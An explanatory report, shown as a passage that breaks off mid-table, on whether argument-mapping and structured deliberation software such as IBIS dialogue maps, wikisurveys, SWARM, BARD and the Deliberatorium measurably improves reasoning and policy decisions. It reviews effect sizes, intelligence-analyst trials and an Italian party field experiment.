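# Whether argument-mapping and structured deliberation software improved real policy decisions

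## What the tools do and how a better decision could be measured

Argument-mapping and structured deliberation software records the reasons for and against a course of action as a diagram of linked claims, a tree of questions and answers, or a list of short statements on which people vote. Planners and computer scientists developed it for disputes in which many people have a stake and the reasoning is hard to follow from ordinary minutes and reports. City councils, national governments, regulators and scientific advisers have since tried it, but it is hard to measure whether any of them made better decisions as a result.

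### Wicked problems

In 1973, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called such disputes "wicked problems". In a "tame" problem, by contrast, people agree on the goal and can recognise a solution. Designing a bridge to carry a known load is a tame problem, even if the calculations are hard. Deciding whether the city needs a bridge is a wicked one, and a database of bridge designs does not help with it, as Mackenzie, Pidd and colleagues (2006) point out in *Wisdom, decision support and paradigms of decision making*.

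In *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity*, Conklin (2005) restates Rittel's account of wicked problems as six traits. People understand the problem only by trying solutions. The work has no natural end, so planners stop when time or money runs out. Solutions are better or worse, never simply right, and the people entitled to judge them disagree. Each problem differs from earlier ones in important ways. Every attempt has lasting consequences; in Rittel's words, "One cannot build a freeway to see how it works." Planners also have no finished list of options to choose from.

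Several of these traits also make the software hard to test. If a problem has no right answer, a researcher cannot mark a group's decision as correct, and if every case is unique, it is hard to judge one by comparing it with another. Conklin would not be much troubled by the lack of a right answer, since he holds that a project depends less on finding one than on who supports it. But a group may reach a shared understanding and still be wrong. Some problems are also less wicked than others. A city cannot build a freeway as a trial, but it can lower the speed limit on some streets and leave others unchanged for comparison.

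### Three families of tool

An argument map shows claims as boxes and marks which claims support or oppose which others. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, trace these diagrams, which were first drawn by hand, to Richard Whately's logic textbook of 1826 and John Henry Wigmore's charts of legal evidence in 1913. Programs such as Rationale, which van Gelder developed, made the boxes easy to move and edit. The user still has to do all the analysis, because Rationale does not evaluate the argument and will accept a question or half a sentence in a box meant for a claim.

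In dialogue mapping, a facilitator draws a live map of a meeting's conversation on a screen that everyone can see, using a notation called IBIS (issue-based information system). Werner Kunz and Rittel described IBIS in 1970, with government in mind from the start. Eight to Late's *From information to knowledge*, a blog post on the notation's history, quotes their aim to "support coordination and planning of political decision processes". Three such systems were running at the time, all on paper, two of them in government agencies. In 1988 Conklin and a colleague, Begeman, described a version for the computer screen, and later programs, including the free Compendium, used the same notation.

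IBIS has three elements: questions, which state issues; ideas, which propose answers to questions; and arguments, which support or oppose ideas. Ideas may attach only to questions and arguments only to ideas, but a question may attach to anything, so participants can challenge any point on the map. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the shared screen is meant to show people that the facilitator has recorded their point and to save them from having to keep the whole discussion in their heads. The aim is for opponents to understand each other's positions well enough to argue about them intelligently, whether or not they agree.

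Structured online consultations work at a larger scale. A public body asks for views, and the software sets the form of the contributions or sorts them. One important type is the wikisurvey, in which participants vote on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, proposed it as a cross between the questionnaire, which is easy to count but limits people to answers the researcher thought of, and the interview, which is open but hard to tally. They cite an earlier experiment on what people value in a job. Almost everyone who saw a list of five answers picked one of them, but nearly 60% of other respondents, who answered in their own words, gave an answer that was not on the list.

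New York's sustainability office built a wikisurvey of this kind in 2010. It began with 25 of the office's ideas and asked residents which of two was better for "creating a greener, greater New York City", for example opening schoolyards as public playgrounds or planting trees where asthma rates were high. After each choice, the site offered another pair until the visitor stopped. Visitors could also submit ideas, which joined the pool once the office approved them. The software picks the pairs, so a campaigner cannot simply vote for one favourite repeatedly. Nobody can endorse everything, because each vote is a choice between two ideas.

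A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. It estimates how much each respondent values each idea, using other respondents' answers to fill gaps, and converts the difference between two values into the probability that the respondent would choose one idea over the other. If a resident values playgrounds half a unit more than trees, the estimated probability of that resident choosing playgrounds is about 69%. An idea's score is the average of these probabilities over all respondents and all other ideas, multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means that the idea would win half its comparisons.

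Polis, a platform best known for its use in Taiwan, shows participants one statement at a time and asks whether they agree or disagree. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) used language models in a survey where the participants themselves clustered, reflected on and ranked each other's answers as they went.

### A speed limit as an IBIS map

Suppose a city council is debating the speed limit on residential streets, now 30 mph. One councillor wants 20 mph signs because most residents favour them and collisions fell in a neighbouring town that put them up. Another says drivers ignore signs and the police have no officers to spare for enforcement. A third suggests that speed humps would do more, and someone objects that humps hold up ambulances. The first councillor accuses the second of not caring about children. Time runs out, and the minutes record a full discussion with views on both sides.

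A facilitator mapping the same meeting might have ended up with this:

- **Question:** What should the speed limit on residential streets be?
  - **Idea:** 20 mph, with signs only
    - **For:** Collisions fell in a neighbouring town that did this
      - **Question:** Did they fall as much on streets that stayed at 30 mph?
    - **For:** Most residents want it
    - **Against:** Drivers ignore signs
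      - **Question:** How could the council get drivers to slow down?
        - **Idea:** Police enforcement
          - **Against:** The police have no officers to spare
        - **Idea:** Speed humps
          - **Against:** Humps hold up ambulances
  - **Idea:** Keep 30 mph

The map shows that nobody gave a reason for keeping the 30 mph limit, although from the minutes there seem to be two camps, one for 20 mph and one for 30. The second councillor objected to signs, and may well want slower traffic. Half the meeting was about how to make drivers slow down, which was not on the agenda. The best evidence for the proposal depends on a factual question that nobody at the meeting could answer, though someone could look it up before the next one. The notation has no place for the remark about children, so the facilitator would have to leave it out or turn it into a question, such as how much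 weight child safety should carry against cost.

An argument map instead examines a single line of reasoning. Take the claim that a 20 mph limit will reduce injuries, because slower traffic injures fewer people. Most listeners would accept this without noticing that a premise is missing. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding it. Any term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise, and any term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must appear in a second premise. Here "20 mph limit" appears in the conclusion but in no premise, and "slower traffic" appears in only one premise and not in the conclusion. The missing premise must connect the two terms by stating that a 20 mph limit will make traffic slower.

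Once the hidden premise has its own box, people can check it. The Department for Transport (2018) found that in English schemes that relied on signs alone, median speed fell by less than 1 mph, though the drivers who had been going fastest slowed down more. So the premise is barely true, and the councillor who distrusted signs had some reason to distrust them. Either kind of map can show a group where it needs a fact, but someone still has to find that fact.

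### From reasoning to results

To improve policy, a tool must first help people reason better. That reasoning must then improve what the group produces, whether a report, a plan or a ranked list. Someone with authority must act on it, and the results must be better than they would have been without the tool. The UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex*, part of its guidance on evaluation, calls such a chain a causal pathway, the step-by-step link between an activity and the change people expect from it.

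The chain can break at any point. A committee that reasons clearly may still write a muddled report, and a minister may not read a good one. The tools also start at different points in the chain. Argument mapping aims first to improve individual reasoning, and dialogue mapping aims first to improve what a group produces together. A wikisurvey may help without improving anyone's reasoning, if it brings officials an idea they had not thought of.

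Researchers have used five broad measures of decision quality, and each tests a different part of the chain.

| Measure | What the researcher looks at | Example from the speed-limit dispute | Step tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers to questions that have a known answer | Do councillors read a table of collision figures correctly? | People reason better |
| Rated quality of reasoning | Judges' marks for an argument or report | How well does the briefing paper support its advice? | People reason better; for a joint report, the group's product improves |
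| Quality of discussion | Transcripts or online posts, scored by a coding scheme | Do speakers give reasons and answer objections? | The passage from individual reasoning to the group's product |
| Uptake | What the authority did with the proposals | Did the council change the limit? | Someone with authority acts |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards, against what would have happened otherwise | Were fewer people hurt? | Results are better |

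Accuracy is the least ambiguous of these measures but the furthest from politics, because it requires questions with known answers, which are tame by definition. Ratings can cover less clear-cut questions, but judges may mistake a tidy layout for good thinking. Researchers usually measure discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for scoring contributions on justification, respect and similar qualities. However, participants can argue well and courteously and still choose a bad plan. Citizens care about outcomes, which are the slowest and most expensive to establish.

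### Reading an effect size

Experiments use tests with different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common unit called the effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, usually measured by the standard deviation. Suppose 100 people practise argument mapping, another 100 take an ordinary course, and all of them then sit the same reasoning test. If the mappers average 66 points, the others average 60, and the standard deviation within each group is 12, the effect size is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5.

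Effect size = (66 − 60) / 12 = 0.5

If the standard deviation had been 24, the same six-point lead would have given an effect of 0.25, because a lead of that size means less when scores vary widely. Even with an effect of 0.5, the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mapper will outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the training did nothing.

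By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same field and explain its practical consequences. For example, an effect of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it were a reliable fall in suicides.

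The effect size also depends on which standard deviation is used. Some studies test the same people before and after training and divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the individual gains, which is often smaller than that of the scores. Suppose a group's average score rises from 60 to 66, with a standard deviation of 12 both times and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second scores (people who start high mostly finish high). The gains then have a standard deviation of about 7.6, so the effect size is 0.79 instead of 0.5, even though people have learned the same amount. A before-and-after study with only one group also cannot separate the effect of the training from the benefit of taking the test twice.

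### Why adoption proves little

Outside the laboratory, uptake is the easiest outcome to measure. Researchers compare a consultation's recommendations with the policy that followed and look for matches. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, calls this the congruency approach and objects that it treats a correlation between two texts as influence. If a council's ruling party promised 20 mph streets in its manifesto, an online consultation later recommended them, and the council then introduced them, the policy would match the recommendation even though the consultation might have changed nothing.

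Some officials pick out the proposals they already liked, a habit called "cherry-picking" or "selective listening". In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) followed 571 proposals from local participation exercises in three Spanish regions. They found that a proposal's chances of being implemented depended strongly on its cost, how far it challenged existing policy and its support within the municipality. They judged implementation by what authorities did, so a proposal that was formally accepted but never acted on counted as not implemented.

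Vrydagh proposes writing down what the decision-makers wanted before they received the recommendations. A recommendation can then have one of five kinds of influence. It may support the existing plan, or make small additions to it, as when residents endorse the 20 mph zone and ask for it to cover one more school. It may also introduce something new, change the mind of a council that had meant to keep the limit at 30 mph, or lead a council to drop its plan. The last three are much better evidence of influence than the first. A lobby group or a deal between parties could still have caused the change, so Vrydagh adds interviews with the people who handled the recommendations.

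A high rate of uptake is evidence that the authority listened to the proposals or already agreed with them, but it doesn't show that the decisions were good. An authority can adopt a foolish proposal, and it can have sound reasons to reject one, as Font and colleagues acknowledge.

### The missing comparison

The outcome measure depends on what would have happened otherwise, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it directly, so evaluators estimate it from a similar group or period that the change did not affect. Studies of 20 mph speed limits show why this comparison matters. Road Safety GB's *What happens to casualties and collisions when a 20mph scheme is implemented?* reports that average collision rates fell by 45% in Hertfordshire's schemes, but the evaluation allowed no comparison with the rest of the county. In Bristol, where a comparison was possible, collisions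 fell in the pilot areas, but by less than in the city as a whole.

Atkins' national *20mph Research Study* avoided this problem by comparing twelve schemes with areas that had kept a 30 mph limit. Accident rates tended to fall in both, according to The Spectator's *Do 20mph speed limits really save lives?*. The Department for Transport concluded that the evidence was insufficient to attribute a significant change in casualties to the new limits. This answers the open question on the council's map and makes the story about the neighbouring town much less persuasive.

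Deliberation software has seldom been tested that way in government. Typically a public body uses a tool once, on a live issue, with no second group working on the same issue by ordinary means. If the participants are pleased and a sensible decision follows, the reason may be the software, the subject, the people who volunteered, or the unusual amount of time everyone spent on the issue. A fair comparison would also have to match the help that comes with the tool. Dialogue mapping uses a skilled facilitator, so a council that wanted to know what the map itself contributed would need to give the other group an equally good facilitator with a whiteboard.

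## Controlled tests of reasoning with students and intelligence analysts

The best-controlled evidence about these tools concerns whether people who use them reason better, which is the first step toward better policy decisions. Most of it comes from university students who took argument-mapping courses and from people who tried out software that the US government commissioned for its intelligence analysts.

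### Argument mapping in the classroom

An argument-mapping course consists mainly of exercises in which students draw the argument in a short text, or map their own argument before writing it up, and an instructor corrects the result. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, Van Gelder (2015) pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses like this in Australia, Europe and the United States, all of which tested students' critical thinking at the start and end. The average gain, weighted toward larger studies, was about 0.7 standard deviations. The gain was 0.85 in the fifteen courses that made mapping their central activity, assigned plenty of homework and had instructors who were good at mapping.

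These are before-and-after figures. At the time, nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps, so van Gelder took the comparison figures from other research. Students gain about 0.11 in a semester just from being at university, and an earlier meta-analysis put the effect of college critical-thinking teaching at 0.34. A later meta-analysis, which Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023) summarises, found an effect of 0.30 for learners from primary school to adulthood. The average mapping course's advantage over ordinary teaching is therefore at most about 0.4. Even that figure holds only if the two sets of courses had similar students, similar tests and equally keen teachers, and people who rebuild a course around a new method are probably keener than most.

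The size of the measured gains also depends on the test. Many of the early studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some questions and differ only trivially in others. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) cite research in which students took both this test and the logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and gained a third as much on the LSAT questions. Nobody knows exactly why, but the difference is a reason to distrust large effects measured only with the California test.

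Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT in their own study at Princeton University. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted to take the seminar when it was full. On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the term than at the start, and comparison students answered 0.5 more.

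Cullen and colleagues report the seminar's 2.1-question advantage as an effect size of 0.71, which they get by dividing it by the spread of the students' gains. Dividing by the spread of first-test scores instead gives about 0.5. The seminar students had also started about 1.5 questions behind, so they had more room to improve. Once the researchers allowed for starting scores, the advantage fell to 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 of the spread in first-test scores. That is still a worthwhile gain on an exam that is hard to teach to.

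The students had never practised LSAT questions in the seminar, so the skill carried over to an untrained task. It also seems to have carried over to writing. A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in an introductory philosophy lecture course, all on the same readings. The seminar essays were better structured and showed a better grasp of the arguments, with an effect size of 0.87. With so few essays, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48. Both tasks also resemble the training, since each involves analysing an argument that someone else has written. Neither required students to gather facts, weigh costs or reach agreement with an opponent.

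Students put in roughly 100 hours over the term, with a three-hour class and another five and a half hours of problem sets each week. Instructors also gave each student individual feedback every week. Davies and colleagues likewise recommend "lots of argument mapping practice" under an experienced instructor. A council can't expect these results from an afternoon's training course.

It is also unclear how much the maps themselves contributed. The comparison students at Princeton had no special training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams, so the study measured the effect of the whole seminar. In *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, Van der Brugge (2018) examined both the Princeton work and an earlier Melbourne project that combined mapping with proven teaching techniques and had mixed results. Van der Brugge concludes that mapping probably succeeds because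 it supports good teaching. This is plausible because an instructor can see from a map exactly where a student has misread the text, which can be hard to spot in an essay.

Later research has not settled the matter, because most of the studies are small. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experimental, like the one at Princeton, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

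### The CREATE programme

Intelligence analysts' work is closer to policy work. They judge how likely something is from incomplete evidence, often alone, and write reports for officials who may act on them. Their mistakes can have severe consequences, as with the reports on Iraqi weapons that governments used to justify the 2003 invasion. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the CREATE programme to find software that would help groups of analysts reason better and explain their reasoning more clearly.

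IARPA funded four university teams. The University of Melbourne built SWARM, a website on which a group drafts a report together, and Monash University led work on BARD, which calculates probabilities from a diagram of causes. George Mason University's Co-Arg paired analysts with a reasoning program, and Syracuse University's TRACE aimed to find out which existing techniques worked. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agency wanted an effect size of at least 0.25 by the end of the first phase, 0.5 by the end of the second and 1.0 by the end of the third. The paper calls the last target ambitious because structured techniques had rarely reliably achieved an effect that large.

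The first experiments used what *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* calls constrained reasoning problems. Such a problem contains all the information needed to solve it and has a correct solution to mark answers against, whereas real intelligence questions rarely have either property.

IARPA also hired an independent team to test all four systems side by side, with individuals using Google's office programs as the comparison. The testers had no stake in any of the systems, so this would have been the programme's most valuable experiment. But they relied on volunteers who received little or no pay, and so many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that the testers stopped early with no statistically useful data. Systems with longer training courses lost more people during training. IARPA closed CREATE in February 2020, and its later REASON programme focused on software that comments on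 an analyst's draft. The main evidence for SWARM and BARD therefore comes from the teams that built them.

### SWARM and its competing drafts

In SWARM's central technique, Contending Analyses, group members first study the problem and post their own draft answers, with reasons. They then comment on each other's drafts, revise their own and rate the results. The highest-rated draft becomes the basis of the group's report, and the members improve it together before submitting it. They write in ordinary prose and do not need to draw an argument map.

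In the speed-limit dispute, one councillor might draft a case for signs, another for speed humps and a third for keeping the limit at 30 mph. The group would then compare three complete arguments, whereas an IBIS map would have split them up by question. Competing drafts would have quickly exposed the gap in that council's discussion, because somebody would have had to write the case for keeping 30 mph.

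In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), the Melbourne team compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organisations' normal methods and tools. The platform reports were better reasoned, with an effect size of 1.37. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen platform report would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time.

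The Melbourne study is more relevant to a government office than any classroom study because its participants were working analysts and it compared the platform with their normal practice. But the platform introduced new software, a new technique and a group of colleagues all at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Korb and colleagues describe US analysts as typically working alone. For any analysts in the Melbourne study who also usually worked alone, the study compared a group's work with one person's.

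The measure was also a rating of how well a report was reasoned, not of whether its conclusion was true. Even so, within months about 100 researchers at Australian universities used the platform to write a report on easing COVID-19 restrictions.

### How BARD calculates

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) combines a diagram called a Bayesian network with a procedure for discussion. Each box in the network represents something that may or may not be true, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table for each box gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Unlike an argument map, the network lets the software calculate how strongly one claim supports another.

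Korb and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a wet lawn. Suppose the lawn gets wet only if it rains or the sprinkler runs, that either is enough on its own, and that the two are independent. To put numbers on it, let the probability of rain be 30% and the probability of the sprinkler 20%. The lawn stays dry only if neither happens, so:

Probability that the lawn is wet = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

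Someone who finds the lawn wet should now think it more likely that the sprinkler ran:

Probability of the sprinkler, given a wet lawn = 0.20 / 0.44 = 0.45

If that person then learns that it rained, the rain fully accounts for the wet grass, so the probability that the sprinkler was on should drop back to 20%. Psychologists call this pattern "explaining away", and experiments show that people find the last adjustment difficult. People also struggle with evidence that is not independent. For example, two positive results from the same type of medical test are weaker evidence than they seem if the same factor could cause a false positive in both.

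A network makes these adjustments automatically once the user has drawn the arrows and entered the probabilities. Korb and colleagues compare it to a calculator, which gives the right total for whatever numbers a person types in. The network stops people from combining their beliefs badly, but it does not correct a belief that was wrong to begin with.

The other half of BARD is the Delphi method, which draws on several people's judgment without letting the most senior or stubborn person dominate. In its classic form, participants never meet. They answer a question separately and anonymously, a facilitator circulates the answers, and everyone may revise their own after seeing the others. After some rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers. For short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, Delphi groups have generally done better than groups that simply talk, and better than an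 average of everyone's first answers.

BARD applies the Delphi method to building a network, in six steps. Analysts identify the hypotheses and the evidence, choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, try the network on different scenarios and write a report. At every step, they must work alone and publish their work before they can see and discuss their colleagues' versions. They don't have to wait for a round to end, which saves time, but they see each other's answers directly, so some of the social pressure that Delphi is designed to remove may return. When the network is finished, the software drafts sentences that explain it, and a template reminds analysts to include things that reports often leave out.

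### The BARD trial

Korb and colleagues expected the independent test to fail and ran their own smaller trial with paid participants. They randomly assigned 256 English-speaking adults with some university experience, recruited largely through Monash University. Of these, 198 used BARD in 25 teams of six to nine, and the other 58 worked alone with Google's office programs.

The five-week trial included three problems, about smoking and cancer, a computer kernel error, and a cyberattack. All three were well suited to Bayesian networks, and the second and third contained traps, one based on explaining away and the other on dependent evidence. The problems included the probabilities participants needed. Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations in the justification, such as noticing that one source was more reliable than another.

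BARD teams earned 41% of the available points on average, and individuals earned 17%. Korb and colleagues report the difference as Glass's delta, which divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation of the comparison group's scores. Delta was 1.6 for the smoking problem, 2.2 for the kernel error and 1.4 for the cyberattack. All three were far above IARPA's target for the first phase and also above its final target, which was set for harder problems.

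As precautions, the team registered its design in advance and taught the individuals pen-and-paper methods of calculating probabilities that could in principle solve every problem. Most working analysts would not have had this training. The markers worked independently of the BARD team, but could often recognise a BARD report from its template. To test whether this biased them, the researchers disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group and had both versions marked. They detected no difference in the scores.

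About half the participants in both groups had left by the final week, but this probably did not inflate BARD's results. Weaker individuals were more likely to quit, and their reports were then missing from the data, which would have raised the comparison group's average, while a team that lost a member still submitted a report. The gap between the groups also did not tend to grow as more people left. In addition, a few of the best individuals seem to have broken the rules by using Bayesian tools of their own.

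Korb and colleagues expected BARD's lead to widen in the second part of the kernel and cyberattack problems, where the calculations became more complicated and the traps appeared, but it widened only a little in one and not detectably in the other. Most of BARD's advantage was already there on the easier material.

### Five heads against one

The trial compared teams that had BARD with individuals who did not, so its large effects combine the benefit of the software with the benefit of working in a team. Nobody compared teams using BARD with teams using Google Docs. Korb and colleagues attribute this to limited resources and IARPA's priorities, and think it highly unlikely that teams with Google Docs would have beaten teams with BARD on these problems. They are probably right, but BARD's lead over such teams could be much smaller than the one the trial measured, and an agency deciding whether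 to buy the software would want to know how much smaller.

Having several people work on a problem might produce a large effect even without special software or discussion. If five people write separate reports with ordinary tools, and the quality of such reports follows a bell curve, the best of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical report. A group that always recognised and submitted its best report would therefore have an effect size of nearly 1.2 against individuals. BARD teams had about five active members a week, and their facilitators could submit the best individual report if they wished. Real groups often fail to recognise their best work, so 1.2 is an upper limit on what five people could gain by selection. The calculation is also relevant to SWARM's 1.37, because choosing the best draft is a central part of Contending Analyses.

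An earlier experiment by Cruz and colleagues, from the same project, better isolates the software's effect. It compared individuals using BARD with its group features switched off to individuals who had Microsoft Word and some general advice on critical thinking. Two of the three problems were the same as in the team trial.

| Comparison | Points earned with BARD | Points earned without | Glass's delta |
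|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with BARD, individuals with Word | 48% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Teams with BARD, individuals with Google's programs | 41% | 17% | 1.7 (average) |

The effect was 0.8 for lone users in the first experiment and 1.7 for teams in the second, but teamwork probably explains little of the difference. The teams scored lower than the lone users had, and the effect doubled because the people without BARD did much worse than in the first experiment. Korb and colleagues note that the first experiment took place in a laboratory, drew on University College London's regular pool of participants and paid substantial bonuses for good answers. They still read the larger effect as some evidence that working in groups helped, and a third experiment supports them. In it, people who had drawn part of a network saw other versions, supposedly by teammates, and then improved their own by between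 0.5 and 1.3 standard deviations. However, the researchers had selected those versions beforehand, so the versions may have been better than a real team's.

The figure of 0.8 is therefore the best available estimate of how much BARD and its training help one person on this kind of problem. This is a large effect for software that people learned in a few hours. The effect rose to 1.4 when Cruz and colleagues counted only the answers to explicit questions and ignored the marks for justification, as expected from a tool that is mainly good at calculating.

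### A technique that did not help

Long before CREATE, intelligence agencies taught their staff structured techniques that could be done with a table on paper. Probably the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a page and the evidence down the side, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is meant to counter the habit of collecting support for a favourite.

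Collisions in the neighbouring town might have fallen because the signs slowed drivers, because there was less traffic, or by chance. The fall fits all three explanations, so it does not help anyone choose between them, even though it was the first councillor's main argument. If collisions had fallen just as much on streets that stayed at 30 mph, that would count against the signs as the cause.

Agencies recommended the method for years without a rigorous test. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to two groups of analysts from the same cohort. One group had just learned the method and used it, while the other had no training in it and worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

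One possible reason is that the table has no field for how common each possibility was beforehand or how strongly each piece of evidence counts. A Bayesian network requires the user to enter both. If that is the explanation, "structured" is too broad a category to be useful, and each technique needs to be tested separately.

Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that the alternatives added up to 100%, which people's raw estimates often fail to do, and averaged the results across analysts. The average error fell by 61%, even though the analysts had not discussed their answers. Any trial that compares a deliberating group with individuals should therefore also test a simple average of the individuals' answers. Averaging requires numerical answers, however, and cannot produce a written argument.

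### Whether raters agree about good reasoning

Researchers have to rely on judges to assess written arguments, and scores on a scale tend to vary a good deal from one judge to the next. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) instead showed raters two arguments side by side and asked which was better justified. The arguments were 279 short explanations that teams in the SWARM project had written for puzzles with known answers, including logic questions, probability problems and a photograph whose location the team had to work out. The raters did not know which answers were correct.

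Novices hired online chose the argument for the more accurate answer 62% of the time. Experts, who had taught or done research in logic and critical thinking, did so 74% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. Two novices looking at the same pair of arguments agreed 71% of the time, and two experts agreed 81% of the time.

Raters agreed with each other more often than they picked the more accurate answer. If novices had either recognised the better answer or guessed, two of them would have agreed at most 62% of the time. They agreed 71% of the time, so they must have shared some preferences unrelated to accuracy. Some of those preferences may be legitimate, because one explanation of a correct answer can be clearer and more complete than another. Others may be for length, confidence or a neat layout. High agreement among judges therefore does not show that they are rewarding the truth.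 When experts compare a right answer with a wrong one, they still prefer the argument for the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

Marcoci and colleagues also found that raters preferred the work of larger teams. The teams ranged from five people to 21, and in some comparisons novices favoured the larger team's argument 82% of the time and experts 85%. There were only 18 teams, and many of their members did little, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But if adding people makes an argument look better reasoned, part of any advantage that a group using a platform has over a person working alone will come from the size of the group.

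### From puzzles to policy

Policy disputes contain puzzles like the ones in these experiments. Suppose the neighbouring town opened a bypass in the same year it put up its 20 mph signs. The bypass and the signs are like the rain and the sprinkler. Once the council learns that the bypass took traffic off residential streets, it should lower its estimate of what the signs achieved. Or suppose police records and a local newspaper both report a fall in collisions. If the newspaper got its numbers from the police, the council should treat the two reports as one piece of evidence. People easily get both puzzles wrong, and the BARD experiments are good evidence that a few hours' training and the right software help them avoid these mistakes.

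The trial's problems gave participants the probabilities, however, whereas a council would have to estimate how likely drivers are to obey a sign, using studies of other towns or the opinions of traffic engineers who disagree. BARD has features for collecting and combining uncertain estimates, but the trial did not use them, and Korb and colleagues list this among the things that most need testing. The estimates could easily matter more than the calculation. A council that started with the common-sense but mistaken belief that 20 mph signs slow traffic a lot would get a precise but misleading answer.

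The people who use the tool in practice will also differ from those in the experiments. IARPA was not very concerned about participants dropping out, because it planned to offer the software to analysts who liked it and let the others work as before. A committee or public consultation can't select its members for their willingness to work with probability tables, and the failed independent test suggests that many people will abandon a demanding system if nobody pays them to continue.

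The participants also had no reason to prefer one explanation of the cyberattack to another. A councillor who has promised voters 20 mph streets has a motive to enter whichever probability supports the policy, and an opponent has a motive to do the opposite. The network would at least show their colleagues which probability the conclusion depends on, so they could debate it directly. Whether they would then agree on a better estimate depends on how they discuss their disagreement, which the trial could not test because its puzzle had a known answer and its participants had no stake in it.

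## Field experiments comparing structured and ordinary online discussion

In 2012 researchers randomly assigned several hundred supporters of Italy's Democratic Party to discuss an electoral law either on a shared argument map or in an ordinary online forum. Unlike the participants in the BARD trial, these supporters had a stake in the answer. A few later experiments have also tested structured discussion outside the laboratory, but none followed a discussion through to a decision.

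### How the Deliberatorium works

The Italian map ran on the Deliberatorium, a website that Mark Klein of MIT has been developing since 2007. The site is based on the IBIS notation of questions, ideas and arguments, but participants build the map themselves instead of having a facilitator draw it. Klein's home page lists Intel and the US Bureau of Land Management among its other users.

In the speed-limit dispute, a resident who wanted speed humps would find the question of how to slow drivers down, check whether anyone had already suggested humps, and add the idea if nobody had. Another resident could then click on that idea and add an argument against it, such as that humps delay ambulances. Each post must make a single point, so someone who wrote "we need humps because nobody obeys signs" would have to split it into an idea and an argument.

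A new post stays pending until a moderator approves it. Moderators move misplaced posts, correct labels, remove duplicates and ask authors to clarify anything obscure. They tell the author about each change, and the author can refuse it. After approval, everyone can see the post, respond to it and rate it from one to five stars. People can also leave casual comments, such as thanks, which do not appear on the map.

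The design is meant to fix the usual problems with forums, which list posts by time. In a long thread, people repeat each other's points, and a quarrel over a side issue can take up everyone's attention. Anyone looking for the best case against a proposal has to read the whole thread.

### The Italian experiment

Klein, Spada and Paulson (2023) write in *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps* that the experiment came about because Insieme per il PD ("Together for the Democratic Party"), a faction of the Democratic Party, wanted a way to consult members online. The rival Five Star Movement was then gaining support with its promise of internet democracy. The faction's leaders chose electoral reform as the topic because it was in the news and did not divide people neatly along ideological lines.

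The organisers advertised on social media and on the faction's website and Facebook page, and 640 unpaid volunteers signed up. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), a case report that one of the experimenters later edited, gives their average age as 48. Two-thirds were men, and 58% had studied beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. The organisers told them in the publicity that this was research and would have only a limited effect on the party's programme.

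The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of 160, balanced for age, education, interest in the topic, influence within the party and other characteristics. Two groups used the Deliberatorium. The other two used a forum made by removing the map from the same website, so that the platforms looked alike. The researchers also divided the faction's four top leaders at random, and the leaders took part anonymously.

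For three weeks, all the groups discussed which electoral law Italy should adopt, what else people should ask about the electoral system, and which topics the party should discuss in future. They then had a week to vote on the proposals. Ten graduate students moderated. They removed only spam and abuse from the forum but checked every post on the map.

| Result | Forum | Argument map |
|---|---|---|
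| People who completed the discussion | 152 | 152 |
| Logins per person | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as on the map | More than twice as many as on the forum |
| Arguments people made for their own ideas | More | Fewer |
| Ratings of other people's posts | Fewer | More |
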